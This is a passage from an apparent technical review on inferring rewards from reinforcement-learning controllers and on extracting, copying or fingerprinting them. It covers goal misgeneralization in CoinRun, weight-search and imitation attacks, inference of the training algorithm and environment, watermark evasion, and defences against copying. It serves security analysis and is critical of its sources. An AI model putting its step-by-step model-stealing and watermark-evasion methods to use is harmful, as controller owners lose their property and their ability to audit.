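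On that surface, every cost that fits the record also predicts the controller's action exactly. Away from it, the error is at most the norm of the difference between the two gain matrices times the distance to the surface. The proof requires only that the controllers be linear, so it also covers controllers A and B from the two-component system, u = −(x₁ + 2x₂) and u = −x₂. Their shared record lies on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. The state (1, 1) is √2 away from that line and the gain difference has norm √2, so the bound is 2, which equals the actual difference between the two commands there. The guarantee does not hold for neural networks, because their outputs can vary nonlinearly between the recorded states.

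In a numerical test, Jin and colleagues inferred a cost from eight state-action pairs of a controller that planned ten steps ahead. They then shortened its horizon to four or two steps and predicted its actions in 1,000 new states. They compared their method with fitting a linear rule directly to the actions, and with an inverse method that wrongly treats the eight pairs as a single plan carried out to the end.

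| Method | Mean error, horizon 4 | Mean error, horizon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring the cost, correct planning model | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Inferring the cost, wrong planning model | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Fitting a linear rule | 0.70 | 1.86 |

The inferred cost was useful even though it was wrong. The record could not determine the true cost matrix, because the matrix had three independent entries and the controller's gain had only two. Adding 5% noise to the actions nearly erased the advantage of the correct planning model, with errors of 0.14 and 0.35 against 0.18 and 0.34.

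An observer who sees only the states can recover less. *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations* (Geadah, Arbelaiz and colleagues, 2025) analyses noisy measurements of a system x′ = Ax + Bu under an optimal controller u = −Kx. Over an infinite horizon, an observer can identify only A − BK from these measurements, the counterpart of the combined coefficient in Vignola and colleagues' example. A, B and the cost matrices Q and R all remain undetermined.

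For instance, the system x′ = x + u with cost x² + u² shrinks x to 0.382 of its value at every step under its best controller, and so does x′ = 0.5x + u with cost 0.25x² + u². The gains are 0.618 and 0.118, so the two controllers choose very different actions even though the states move identically. It is possible to forecast the states without telling these cases apart, but not to know the controller.

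Geadah and colleagues show that measuring the actions as well narrows the possibilities, although many pairs of Q and R can still fit one gain. A finite horizon also helps, because the best gain then changes as the end approaches and each step gives a new equation. Zhang and Ringh (2022), in *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems*, prove that in a finite-horizon problem with known dynamics, a fixed control cost and starting states in every direction, the remaining cost terms are identifiable. This does not help with the pendulum controller, whose rule cannot change towards the end of an episode because its inputs do not include the time.

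### If the controller is not optimal

All these methods assume that the controller is optimal, or noisily optimal in a known way, for some reward. An undertrained network breaks that assumption, and the observer may not notice. Cao and colleagues proved that any policy that gives every action some probability is exactly optimal for some reward, so a perfect fit is no evidence that training succeeded.

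If an undertrained network in the three-state example moves from A to B as often as from A to C, the method will return a reward that makes the two moves equally good. The observer will then mistake the network's lack of training for indifference between the moves.

The one-number system shows how the error carries over into predictions. If training on the cost x² + u² stops at a gain of 0.5 instead of 0.618, an observer who assumes optimality will infer the cost 0.5x² + u², with half the true weight on x². If a stronger motor then doubles the effect of each action, so that x′ = x + 2u, the best gain is 0.414 for the true cost and 0.366 for the inferred one. The network still uses 0.5 because its weights have not changed.

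This last number reflects a more general difficulty. Solving for the best controller under an inferred reward predicts what a newly trained controller would do, which may differ from what the existing one does. Jin and colleagues' method worked at new horizons because their controller solves its planning problem again at every step, whereas a finished network usually just applies the function it learned in training.

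Restricting the possible rewards can expose a wrong assumption, because it may leave no reward that fits the behaviour exactly. When Cao and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state, they get more equations than unknowns, and for many policies no reward satisfies them all. Similarly, the wrong planning model in Jin and colleagues' test could not reproduce the noiseless record exactly. Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or noisily optimal in the assumed way, and leave the effects of this to future work.

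### From the true reward to new situations

Even an observer who knows the true reward may fail to predict behaviour in new situations. Several goals may fit the training tasks equally well, and the reward does not determine which of them the network's behaviour will match elsewhere.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The researchers used PPO to train networks on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the character still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

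Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: the network remains competent in the new situation but earns little reward, because it acts as if it were maximising a different one. They found it in three other tasks:

- In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the network went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.
- In a maze where the target was a yellow diagonal line, they later offered a yellow gem and a red line. The network went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
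- In a maze where keys open chests and only chests earn reward, they trained with twice as many chests as keys and tested with the reverse. The network often collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

The CoinRun network might have learned to run to the wall that the coin always lay beside, rather than to run right, since either rule fits the results. When the researchers made the wall passable, the character went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Yet PPO's value network, trained in the same run, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and across 950 images a visible coin made no noticeable difference to those estimates. So even someone with the value network would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

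The behaviour was consistent across several random seeds, so an outsider who trained a few networks on the same levels could have discovered it. Neither the reward formula alone nor a record from the training levels, where reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end coincide, would have been enough. Langosco and colleagues compare this to the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning that only new environments can resolve.

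Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. Their test compares the probability of a path if the controller is pursuing some goal with its probability if the controller is following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a controller heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost. In principle, an observer could use such a test before trying to infer a reward, but they acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

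More varied training reduces the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the network to find coins anywhere. In the cheese maze, by contrast, the network kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

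*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. If the coin is away from the end in 1% of levels, a network that ignores it there loses at most about 1% of the achievable reward, so training on the average return does little to correct it. The paper proposes training on the levels with the largest regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the network's own. This gives more weight to levels that separate the two goals, however rare they are. The approach was promising in experiments, so an outsider would also need to know how the training algorithm chose its levels.

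*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the outsider's question as one of predicting what a network will do in new environments from how it was trained. The study covers more than 100 training pipelines, many with several stages, and tests each resulting network in over 250 new environments. It notes that researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages affects behaviour in new situations. LeLaR's satellite controller was also trained in a sequence of stages.

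## Combining a known reward with observed actions

An outsider who has both the reward and a record of the controller's actions can use the reward to narrow down the possible weights, then use the record to rule out many of those that remain.

Sajid and colleagues used this idea to build an extraction attack. The attacker lists every critical point of J and discards the ones that disagree with the recorded actions, rather than trying to guess the unknown training settings.

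The attacker is a passive observer who wants a copy that is accurate to within a tolerance ψ in every state. Recorded actions alone cannot guarantee this, so Sajid and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the network's architecture, a bounded region containing its weights, and an approximation of J. The approximation is off by at most m for any weights in the region. The bound m has to cover mistakes about the reward, the dynamics and the starting states, as well as the error from averaging over a limited number of simulated runs.

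### Listing candidates, then discarding them

The first phase, which Sajid and colleagues call the offline phase, uses no recorded actions:

1. Lay an evenly spaced grid over the region of possible weights and compute the approximate J at every grid point.
2. At each grid point, raise one weight by a small step c, compute J again and divide the change by c. Doing this for every weight gives an estimate of the gradient, one slope per weight.
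3. For each weight, fit a smooth function to the estimated slopes, which gives a formula for the slope between grid points too.
4. Search for weights at which every fitted slope is within an error margin of zero. Record them as a candidate, search for another candidate at least a distance b from all earlier ones, and repeat until none remain.

The last step uses an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of formulas and can show when none exist. The paper's formula for this step joins the distance conditions with "or", but the method needs "and". With "or", the search could keep returning almost the same weights forever.

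For example, suppose a controller with one weight computes u = θx for x between −1 and 1, and its objective is J(θ) = −(θ² − 1)². The critical points of J are peaks at −1 and +1 and a local minimum at 0. With an error margin of 0.4, the search accepts weights within about 0.05 of either peak and within about 0.1 of zero. If b is 0.05, it returns two or three candidates near each peak and three to five around zero, so a single critical point can account for several candidates. The candidates around zero are useless because gradient ascent would almost never end at a local minimum, but the search accepts them because it checks only that the slope is small.

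In the second, online phase, the attacker compares each candidate's action with the recorded one and discards the candidate if they differ by more than ψ. Suppose the true weight is −1 and ψ is 0.05. At x = 0.5, the original outputs −0.5, while candidates with weights near 0 output about 0 and those with weights near +1 output about 0.5, so a single observation removes both groups. An observation at x = 0 removes no candidates, because they all output zero there.

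### The error margin

If the margin is too narrow, the search can miss the true weights. Sajid and colleagues therefore derive a limit on how far the fitted slope for weight j can be from the true one:

e_j = cL_j + 2m/c + ζ_j + η(L̂_j + L̃_j)

| Term | Source of the error |
|---|---|
| cL_j | The true slope can change over the step c, at a rate of at most L_j |
| 2m/c | The approximate J may be too high at one end of the step and too low at the other, by up to m each time |
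| ζ_j | The fitted function may miss the estimated slopes at the grid points, by at most ζ_j |
| η(L̂_j + L̃_j) | Between grid points a distance η apart, the fitted function and the estimated slopes can change, at rates of at most L̂_j and L̃_j |

A smaller step reduces the first term but increases the second. If L_j is 8 and m is 0.01, the best step is 0.05, which makes each term 0.4. Halving their total would require an approximation of J that is four times as accurate.

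Sajid and colleagues use c = 0.05 in both tests, so an error of 1 in J can, at worst, shift an estimated slope by 40. If the approximation is too high by the same amount everywhere, the error cancels in the subtraction. But if the error varies with the weights, as it would if the attacker had the wrong friction or mass, the slopes will be wrong.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let G be the most that the action in any state can change per unit change in the weights. The attacker chooses b no larger than ψ/G. The main theorem then guarantees that at least one candidate takes an action within ψ of the original's in every state.

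The true weights θ\* are a critical point, so the true slopes there are zero and the fitted slopes are within the margin, which means θ\* passes the search condition. The search ends only when every point that passes is within b of some candidate, so some candidate is within b of θ\*. That candidate's action differs from the original's by at most Gb, which is no more than ψ.

The online phase never discards the good candidate, because that candidate's error is below ψ everywhere. Other candidates may also remain, so the theorem does not identify which one is good.

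The reward matters because it shortens the list of candidates. Without it, an attacker could still get this guarantee by covering the whole region with candidates, since one of them would be within b of θ\*. With 11 weights between −1 and 1 and b = 0.02, this would take at least 5 × 10²¹ candidates.

### The pendulum and the mountain car

Sajid and colleagues tested the attack on two simulated tasks, each with a small network trained by PPO. One was the pendulum, with the same reward formula as in Gymnasium. The other was the mountain car, which has to reach the top of a hill on its right. It earns 100 points for getting there and loses 0.1 times the square of the applied force at every step. For each task, they ran the online phase 25 times from different starting states, with 150 observations per run.

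| | Pendulum | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance ψ | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Distance b | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Candidates after the offline phase | 2,047 | 9,136 |
| Candidates within b of the true weights | 5 | 7 |
| Candidates left after 150 observations | 1 to 13 | 2 to 23 |
| Average number left | 4.24 | 6.13 |

On the pendulum, less than one full episode of data always eliminated at least about 99% of the candidates. Sajid and colleagues describe one run that left two candidates, which they compared with the original at random points across the whole state space. The largest error of one of them was 0.037, just under the strict tolerance of 1% of the range of torques.

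The mountain-car test is much less demanding. According to Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous*, the force ranges from −1 to 1, so a tolerance of 0.55 is more than half of full force. A candidate that pushes left with a force of 0.1 would count as matching an original that pushes right with 0.4. (The preprint by Sajid and colleagues gives this tolerance as 0.04 in one sentence, a misprint that the published version corrects.)

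One of the mountain-car runs left three candidates, all of which stayed within the tolerance throughout the recording. Two also stayed within it across the state space, one of them with a largest error of 0.463, but the third exceeded it in states the recording had not covered. Sajid and colleagues could see this because they had the original network. An attacker could not have told from the recording which candidate was wrong.

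The attacker could still learn something by comparing the survivors. If the theorem holds, the original's action is always within ψ of at least one survivor's. So in a state where all the survivors agree to within 0.01, any of them predicts the original's action to within ψ + 0.01. Where they disagree, the attacker knows the prediction is unreliable.

The tests do not show how much the reward contributed, because Sajid and colleagues did not compare their method with fitting a network of the same shape to the actions alone. That might have worked just as well for the pendulum, whose network has only 11 weights. The 150 recorded actions give 150 equations for those weights, though many of the equations may be nearly redundant.

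### What the candidate counts mean

Some of the reported counts are inconsistent with the theorem. Five pendulum candidates were within b of the true weights, so all five should have stayed within ψ in every state and survived every recording. But some recordings left only one candidate, and the average number left was below five. On the mountain car, seven candidates should always have survived, but as few as two did.

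The likely reason is that Sajid and colleagues estimated G from data and got too low a value. For the pendulum, their choices of ψ and b imply that G is at most 2, but the angular velocity can reach 8. If a hidden unit has an output weight of 1 and the inputs are not rescaled, changing the unit's weight on velocity by 0.02 can change the torque by as much as 0.16, four times the tolerance. If G is too low, the attacker spaces the candidates too far apart, and the guarantee no longer holds.

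Symmetries make the counts harder to interpret. A network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output would have eleven weights. If the hidden units use tanh, swapping them and flipping their signs gives eight sets of weights that compute the same function. All eight are critical points, so a complete search should find a candidate near each. If every candidate had such copies, the 2,047 candidates would represent only about 256 different functions, or fewer if several candidates are near the same critical point.

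A complete list would also normally leave at least eight survivors, one near each copy of the true weights, but some recordings left only one. The low estimate of G could explain some of the missing copies. The search region may also have excluded some, or the solver may have missed them. Sajid and colleagues do not report the region's limits.

ReLU units would cause a bigger problem, because rescaling them gives a continuous family of networks that compute the same function. Suppose a unit's incoming weights, including its bias, have a combined length of 1 and its outgoing weight is also 1. Halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing one gives an equivalent network, as does the reverse, and these two networks are about 2.1 apart. Covering the path of equivalent networks between them with b = 0.02 takes at least 53 candidates. For two such units, it takes more than 2,800, which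 exceeds the entire reported list.

The number of survivors is therefore a poor measure of success, because eight survivors could all be copies of the right controller, while two could be different controllers that happen to agree on the recorded data. The mountain-car run with three survivors had this second problem. Reporting how many different functions survive would be more informative, counting two candidates as the same if their actions stay within a small tolerance of each other in every state.

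### Whether the assumptions hold

The attacker needs to know the network's architecture, because the grid covers the weights of only one architecture. If the attacker guesses the wrong one, the theorem's guarantee does not apply. The attacker also needs a reliable value of m. J is harder for outsiders to reproduce when a team varies its simulator during training, as LeLaR's team did.

The proof also requires training to have ended at a critical point. Noisy gradients, stopping rules and PPO's substitute objective make this doubtful. If every slope at the final weights is at most ε, the attacker can add ε to the margin and keep the guarantee. But the attacker doesn't know ε, and a wider margin lengthens the list. Near an isolated critical point, doubling the margin for all 11 weights can make the search volume about 2,000 times larger.

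Exploration noise creates another mismatch, because Sajid and colleagues define J for a controller that always outputs its chosen action, while PPO adds random noise to the actions during training. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) shows that training on noisy actions amounts to optimizing a smoothed version of the objective. Smoothing makes rough objectives easier to optimize, but it can also move their maxima.

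Suppose a one-step task gives an action a the reward a − a³/3, which has a peak at a = 1. If training adds noise with standard deviation σ to an intended action μ, the average reward is

μ(1 − σ²) − μ³/3

With σ = 0.6, the peak is at μ = 0.8. An attacker who calculated J without noise would look for the controller near μ = 1. With σ above 1, the peak disappears.

If training also adjusts the noise, the mismatch may eventually disappear. Wang and colleagues prove that a strict local maximum of the smoothed objective, over both the intended action and the amount of noise, must have zero noise. But a run can stop long before the noise reaches zero. An attacker who knew σ could add the same noise to the simulations, so σ is one more training setting the attacker would need to find out.

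### Smoothness and ReLU networks

The error margin is valid only if the slopes of J do not change too abruptly. Sajid and colleagues assume that the reward is bounded and that the controller's output has bounded first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. But they describe their controllers as ReLU networks, which do not have a second derivative everywhere. For the controller ReLU(θx) at x = 1, the derivative with respect to θ jumps from 0 to 1 as θ passes zero, so there is no second derivative there. Averaging over many starting states can smooth out such jumps in J, but the proof would have to show that it does. Tanh networks with bounded weights and inputs do meet the assumption about derivatives.

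Even for tanh networks, the three assumptions are not enough. Suppose a controller always outputs θ and receives a reward of 1 if its action is positive and 0 otherwise. The reward is bounded, the output's first derivative is 1, and its second derivative is 0. But J jumps from 0 to 1 at θ = 0, so it is not differentiable there.

The gap comes from the result that Sajid and colleagues use to limit how fast the slopes change. They take it from *Hessian Aided Policy Gradient*, by Shen, Hassani and colleagues, which assumes bounds on the derivatives of log π_θ(a | s) for a random policy. That paper and *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) both describe this kind of assumption as common in the field. It makes J smooth even if the reward jumps, because a small change in the weights only slightly changes how often the policy takes each action. This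 reasoning does not apply to a controller without randomness, so its J may not be smooth when the reward jumps.

Sajid and colleagues also copy the formula incorrectly. Among other differences, they divide by 1 − γ⁴, while Shen and colleagues divide by (1 − γ)⁴. At γ = 0.99, the first is about 0.04 and the second is 0.00000001.

The mountain car's reward jumps by 100 points when the car reaches the goal. If raising one weight by 0.05 makes a run that would have just missed the goal reach it, the estimated slope for that run is about 2,000 before discounting. The change in J may be gradual when averaged over random starting positions, but the assumptions do not ensure this.

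Wang and colleagues found that the pendulum's objective is smooth, which makes it an easier case. On a chaotic system such as the double pendulum, an estimated slope could depend heavily on the choice of c, so the successful pendulum test is weak evidence that the method would work on such systems.

### The cost of listing critical points

The grid quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. With ten values per weight, the pendulum network's 11 weights give 10¹¹ grid points. Estimating 11 slopes at each point can take 12 evaluations of J, and each evaluation requires many simulated episodes. A computer that could evaluate J a million times per second would need about two weeks for the whole grid.

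The size of the mountain-car network is unclear. Sajid and colleagues describe it as having "3 layers and 13 neurons/layer". Taken literally, this would give a network with two inputs and one output 53 weights if it has one hidden layer and 235 if it has two, so the grid would have 10⁵³ or 10²³⁵ points. The description makes more sense if 13 is the total number of weights, as in a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. The grid then has 10¹³ points, or about 1.6 million if each weight takes only three values.

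The same method would need 10⁴⁵⁴⁵ grid points for the cart controller's 4,545 weights. Even with only two values per weight, it would need about 10¹³⁶⁸, so faster computers would make no practical difference.

A coarse grid also lengthens the list of candidates. Around any point where the fitted slopes are all zero, every set of weights within a distance η passes the search condition, because the margin includes the term ηL̂_j. If this neighbourhood lies inside the search region, covering it takes at least

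(η/b)^l

candidates, where l is the number of weights. With ten values per weight between −1 and 1, η is 0.2. For the pendulum's b of 0.02, the list would need at least 10¹¹ candidates, far more than the 2,047 reported.

To keep the list that short, η could be at most about 0.04. This would require about 50 values per weight, or 5 × 10¹⁸ grid points, and computing J once at each would take more than 150,000 years at a million evaluations per second. Sajid and colleagues must therefore have searched a much smaller region, used a narrower margin than the theorem requires, or stopped before the list was complete. We cannot tell which, because they do not report the grid spacing, the number of samples or the running time. Their results show that they found some good candidates, but not that an attacker could carry out the full guaranteed search, even for 11 weights.

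### Searching without a grid

An alternative to the grid is to start from many random sets of weights and move each one towards the nearest critical point, for example by reducing the squared length of the gradient, ‖∇J‖², until it reaches zero. However, the search can get stuck where the gradient is small but not zero.

Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, illustrate the problem with a function that, along one of its two variables, is

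f(x) = x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x

The slope of f, x³ − 6x + 9, is zero only at x = −3, but it has a local minimum of about 3.3 at x = √2. A search that starts at x = 2 and reduces the slope in small steps stops at x = √2, where f is still rising.

Frye and colleagues then tested a more sophisticated method on neural networks. It found accurate critical points on a linear network, where the exact ones are known. On a nonlinear network with the same architecture and data, the gradients at the end of the search were many orders of magnitude larger, and no run showed the rapid final convergence expected near a critical point. These networks learned from fixed data, and reinforcement learning would add noise to every gradient. The theorem also requires finding every critical point, and even a reliable search from random starts would not establish that none had been missed.

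Exact formulas for the critical points would solve both problems, but researchers have them only for simple networks trained on fixed data. *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (2026) classifies all the critical points of networks with one hidden layer and a cubic activation that learn a straight-line function. *Error Bound Analysis for the Regularized Loss of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) describes all the critical points of deep networks without activation functions, if the hidden layers are wide enough. These points generally form connected sets, so an attacker would have to cover whole surfaces with candidates, as with rescaled ReLU units.

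An attacker could at least shorten the list by using J a second time. A deployed controller presumably earns a good return, so the attacker could discard candidates with poor returns before looking at any actions. This would remove many valleys and saddle points, but the attacker would have to find them first, so it would not reduce the computation the grid requires.

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have scaled the method to networks of ordinary size. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead describes attacks that imitate a controller's behaviour. It also notes that deployed controllers typically reveal only discrete actions, which would undermine Sajid and colleagues' guarantee. When a controller chooses between "left" and "right", a tiny change in the weights can switch the action, so no finite G exists and no distance b is small enough to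 ensure a match in every state.

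## Copying behaviour and inferring the training method

Most researchers who try to extract a controller train a second network to act like it, rather than looking for its weights. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, give two reasons. Different weights can produce the same outputs, and no observer can find the weights of a dead unit, because they never affect the output.

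A copy's return and its fidelity, meaning how closely its actions match the original's, are separate measures of success. In CartPole, for example, a copy can earn exactly the original's return but push the cart differently at most steps.

An early experiment by Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, did not directly measure either kind of success. They recorded 1,000 to 5,000 steps of CartPole controllers trained with DQN, A2C and PPO. They trained new networks on the recorded states, actions and rewards, then let the networks continue learning from their own attempts at the task. Even a high return would not have shown that a network had copied the original, because it could have come from this further training.

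Behzadan and Hsu wanted to use the copies to attack the originals. They looked for small false sensor readings that changed a copy's action, then fed the same readings to the original. With copies made from 5,000 recorded steps, these readings changed the original's action 156 to 175 times per 500-step episode, depending on the algorithm. With 1,000 steps, they did so 3 times for DQN, 22 for A2C and 75 for PPO. More data evidently made the copies more like the originals, but the counts are only a rough guide to fidelity, because false readings can also transfer between networks that aren't copies of each other.

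### Guessing the training algorithm

In Chen and colleagues' attack, the attacker first guesses which algorithm trained the controller, then uses that algorithm to build a copy. The attacker can run the controller in its normal environment and record its states and actions, but knows nothing about its architecture or training.

For the first stage, Chen and colleagues used two tasks, CartPole and the Atari game Pong. For each task, they trained 50 networks with each of five algorithms: DQN, PPO, A2C, and two other policy-gradient methods, ACER and ACKTR. They kept only networks that earned a good return and recorded 50 action sequences from each, or 12,500 per task. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, learned to identify the algorithm from 200 actions alone.

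The table gives its accuracy on CartPole, first for networks trained with the default settings and then for networks with one setting changed. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Settings of the tested networks | A2C | PPO | ACER | ACKTR | DQN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 82% | 99% | 54% | 82% | 95% | 82.4% |
| Learning rate 50% higher | 73% | 98% | 58% | 86% | 80% | 79% |
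| Learning rate 20% lower | 86% | 91% | 52% | 91% | 72% | 78.4% |
| Twice as many training steps | 71% | 83% | 71% | 87% | 88% | 80% |
| One extra layer | 72% | 65% | 59% | 66% | 96% | 71.6% |

The default row may overstate how well the method works. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the sequences to training and 20% to testing, so practically every test sequence came from a network that had also supplied training sequences. The classifier could have scored well partly by recognising individual networks. The other rows are better evidence because they required newly trained networks, and their averages are still 72% to 80%.

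DQN may be easy to recognise because a trained DQN controller always takes the action with the highest score, while controllers trained with the other four algorithms choose partly at random. If so, an owner who turned off that randomness would make the algorithms harder to tell apart. The classifier also must pick one of five labels, so it cannot correctly identify a controller trained in some other way.

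Even a correct label for the training algorithm leaves most of the training settings unknown. Hundal and colleagues compared five public versions of PPO and found that they performed very differently, though all five would count as PPO here.

### Building the copy

The second stage uses generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains the copy against a second network, called the discriminator. The discriminator estimates whether a given state and action came from the original or the copy. The copy receives a reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the original's, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the copy to increase this reward. Unlike behavioural cloning, this method runs the copy in the environment during training, so the copy can learn to correct errors that would otherwise build up over a run.

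Chen and colleagues argue that the attacker needs the original's algorithm because their theorem requires the copy and the original to come from the same class of possible controllers. But that class depends mainly on the architecture, and PPO and A2C can train exactly the same network, so the support for matching the algorithm comes from their experiments. In 30 attempts per algorithm on CartPole, copies often reached the original's return when trained with the same algorithm and rarely did when trained with a different one. In one example, a PPO copy of an ACER controller never reached the ACER controller's return.

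Chen and colleagues report that copies can achieve 100% of the original's return. But they repeat the imitation until a copy does well enough, so this figure doesn't describe a typical attempt.

To measure fidelity, they gave the original and the copy the same states, sampled 100 actions from each and compared the frequencies using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. For PPO, the divergence was below 0.05 in 97% of states, but this is not the rate at which the two networks chose the same action. By the paper's formula, with natural logarithms, the divergence is below 0.05 even if the original pushes left half the time and the copy does so 71% of the time.

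The copy still behaved much more like the original than a network trained from scratch with the same algorithm did, as that network's actions were often very different. Using the same algorithm was therefore not enough to reproduce the behaviour, and most of the copy's similarity to the original came from imitation.

Another of their experiments shows how little such a copy may reveal about the original's behaviour in unusual states. An owner can watermark a controller by training it to take prearranged actions in a few states that never occur in normal use, then check a suspected copy for the same responses. Chen and colleagues watermarked CartPole controllers using five such states, then copied them. The copies matched the originals' returns in normal runs but behaved quite differently in the watermark test. This difference would help a thief avoid detection, but an auditor who studied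 the copy would have missed behaviour that the owner had trained into the original.

### Copying without the environment

In *Stealthy Imitation*, Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz (2024) consider a querying observer with even less side information, who has no access to the environment and doesn't know what the inputs mean or what values they normally take. If one input is a temperature near 300 and another is an angle near 0.1, queries that set both near 1 would reveal little about normal operation.

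Their method assumes that a controller responds in complicated ways to states it met in training and more simply elsewhere. If so, the states where it is hardest to imitate are probably the normal ones. The attacker repeats four steps:

1. Draw queries from a bell curve for each input, starting with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and record the controller's actions.
2. Train a copy on these pairs by behavioural cloning.
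3. Train a discriminator to tell the copy's actions from the original's. Queries where it easily recognises the original get a high score.
4. Recompute the mean and spread of each input, using the scores as weights.

For example, if three queries have values 0, 1 and 2 for some input and scores of 1, 1 and 2, the new mean is 1.25. The search therefore moves towards the values where the copy does worst. At the end, the attacker picks the distribution that was hardest to imitate and trains a final copy on it.

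Zhuang and colleagues set aside a million queries for the final copy and used at least 100,000 in each earlier round. At InnoCube's rate of one command per second, a million queries would take about 12 days. A controller that answers over a network could respond much faster.

The attack consistently outperformed earlier methods adapted to the same problem in tests on SAC controllers for the simulated robots Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The tests measured the copy's return as a share of the original's and how closely the estimated distribution of states matched the true one, but neither is a measure of fidelity.

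The central assumption will not hold for every controller. The rule u = −0.618x is equally easy to copy at any x, so the difficulty of copying it does not indicate where it normally operates. The method also draws each input independently. The squares of the pendulum's inputs cos β and sin β always add up to 1, but the squares of independent draws almost never do, so nearly every query would describe an impossible rod position.

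As a defence, Zhuang and colleagues suggest answering any query outside the valid range with a random action. The controller still works normally, because real states are always in range, and the attacker can't easily tell which answers are meaningless. In their tests, this greatly weakened the attack. However, the controllers they attacked always give the same answer to the same valid input, so if the defence draws a new random action each time, an attacker can expose it by sending an invalid query twice. The owner could prevent this by giving each invalid input a fixed, arbitrary answer.

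### Mixing policies to mislead a copyist

An owner can also make the record of normal runs misleading. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, do this by deploying several controllers. The owner picks one at random to control each run from start to finish, and the record doesn't show which one was used.

Suppose two controllers reach a goal on a ring, one by always going clockwise and the other by always going anticlockwise. A clone trained on their combined record learns to go each way some of the time from the same position, so it keeps turning back.

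Zhan and colleagues train the group of controllers, or ensemble, to maximise

J(ensemble) − β J(clone)

where β sets how much the owner values a poor result for the clone. No clone exists yet at this stage, so the algorithm simulates one by choosing again between the controllers at every step.

The idea was tested on a 10 by 10 grid, where the controller loses one point per step until it reaches a corner. The table shows average returns for two pairs of controllers. The best possible controller averages −9.

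| Deployed pair | Return of the pair | Return of its clone |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to mislead a clone | −16.24 | −44.27 |
| Ordinary pair with a similar return | −16.74 | −16.67 |

The clone of the misleading pair did badly even though it had a million recorded steps to learn from. But the protection also made the owner's runs take about 80% longer than those of the best controller.

The clone has high fidelity in the sense that, in each state, it takes each action about as often as the pair does. Its return is low because it doesn't stay with one controller for a whole run. Like the controller that waits five steps before it moves, the pair effectively has a memory that the record omits.

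An observer who remembers earlier steps can often work out which controller is running. On the ring, the previous move is enough. In preliminary tests against such observers, Zhan and colleagues found only a small difference between the pair's return and the clone's, so the method gives little protection against them.

Behzadan and Hsu propose a simpler defence in which the controller chooses at random among actions whose estimated returns are close to the best. (The inequality in their printed algorithm is reversed, so it would select actions whose estimated returns are too far below the best.) Like exploration noise, this randomness means a copyist needs more data but also sees more varied states.

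### Inferring where a controller trained

Behaviour can also contain information about the training environment. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, give the example of a network trained to find its way across a grid with obstacles. When they removed all the obstacles, the network still followed its old route around where they had been.

They then tried to infer floor plans from navigation controllers whose only inputs were the distances to the nearest obstacles in eight directions. The attacker can query the controller and knows the reward, the goal's position and some rules about the building, such as that walls are one cell thick. The attack uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It generates random floor plans, trains a controller on each and counts how often that controller acts like the target. It keeps the best plans, combines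 and randomly alters them to make new ones, and repeats.

On 20 floor plans of 7 by 7 cells, this search correctly classified 95.83% of cells as wall or free space for a policy-gradient controller and 89.55% for a DQN controller. These rates correspond to about two and five wrong cells per plan, respectively. Random search, which ran slightly longer, got 68.55% and 61.31%. Pan and colleagues attribute the better policy-gradient result to the attacker seeing the probability of every action, whereas DQN gave only the chosen action.

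Pan and colleagues point out that recovering an environment from a controller is an ill-posed problem, because several environments can lead to the same behaviour. The rules about buildings excluded many of these environments. In a second set of tests, the attacker had a complete list of possible environments, such as six versions of the Hopper robot with different weights, joint friction or motor strength. Pan and colleagues trained 32 controllers in each version and measured their returns in all the versions. They then trained a classifier on eight of each 32 to identify the training environment from the pattern of returns, and tested it on the rest.

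| Task | Possible environments | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 6 | 81.3% |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 82.3% |
| Bipedal walker | 9 | 88.9% |
| Car racing, with different road friction | 5 | 94.3% |

These results come from controllers kept separate for testing, so they avoid the main weakness of Chen and colleagues' default test. But the attacker must know that the true environment is on the list and be able to run the controller in every version.

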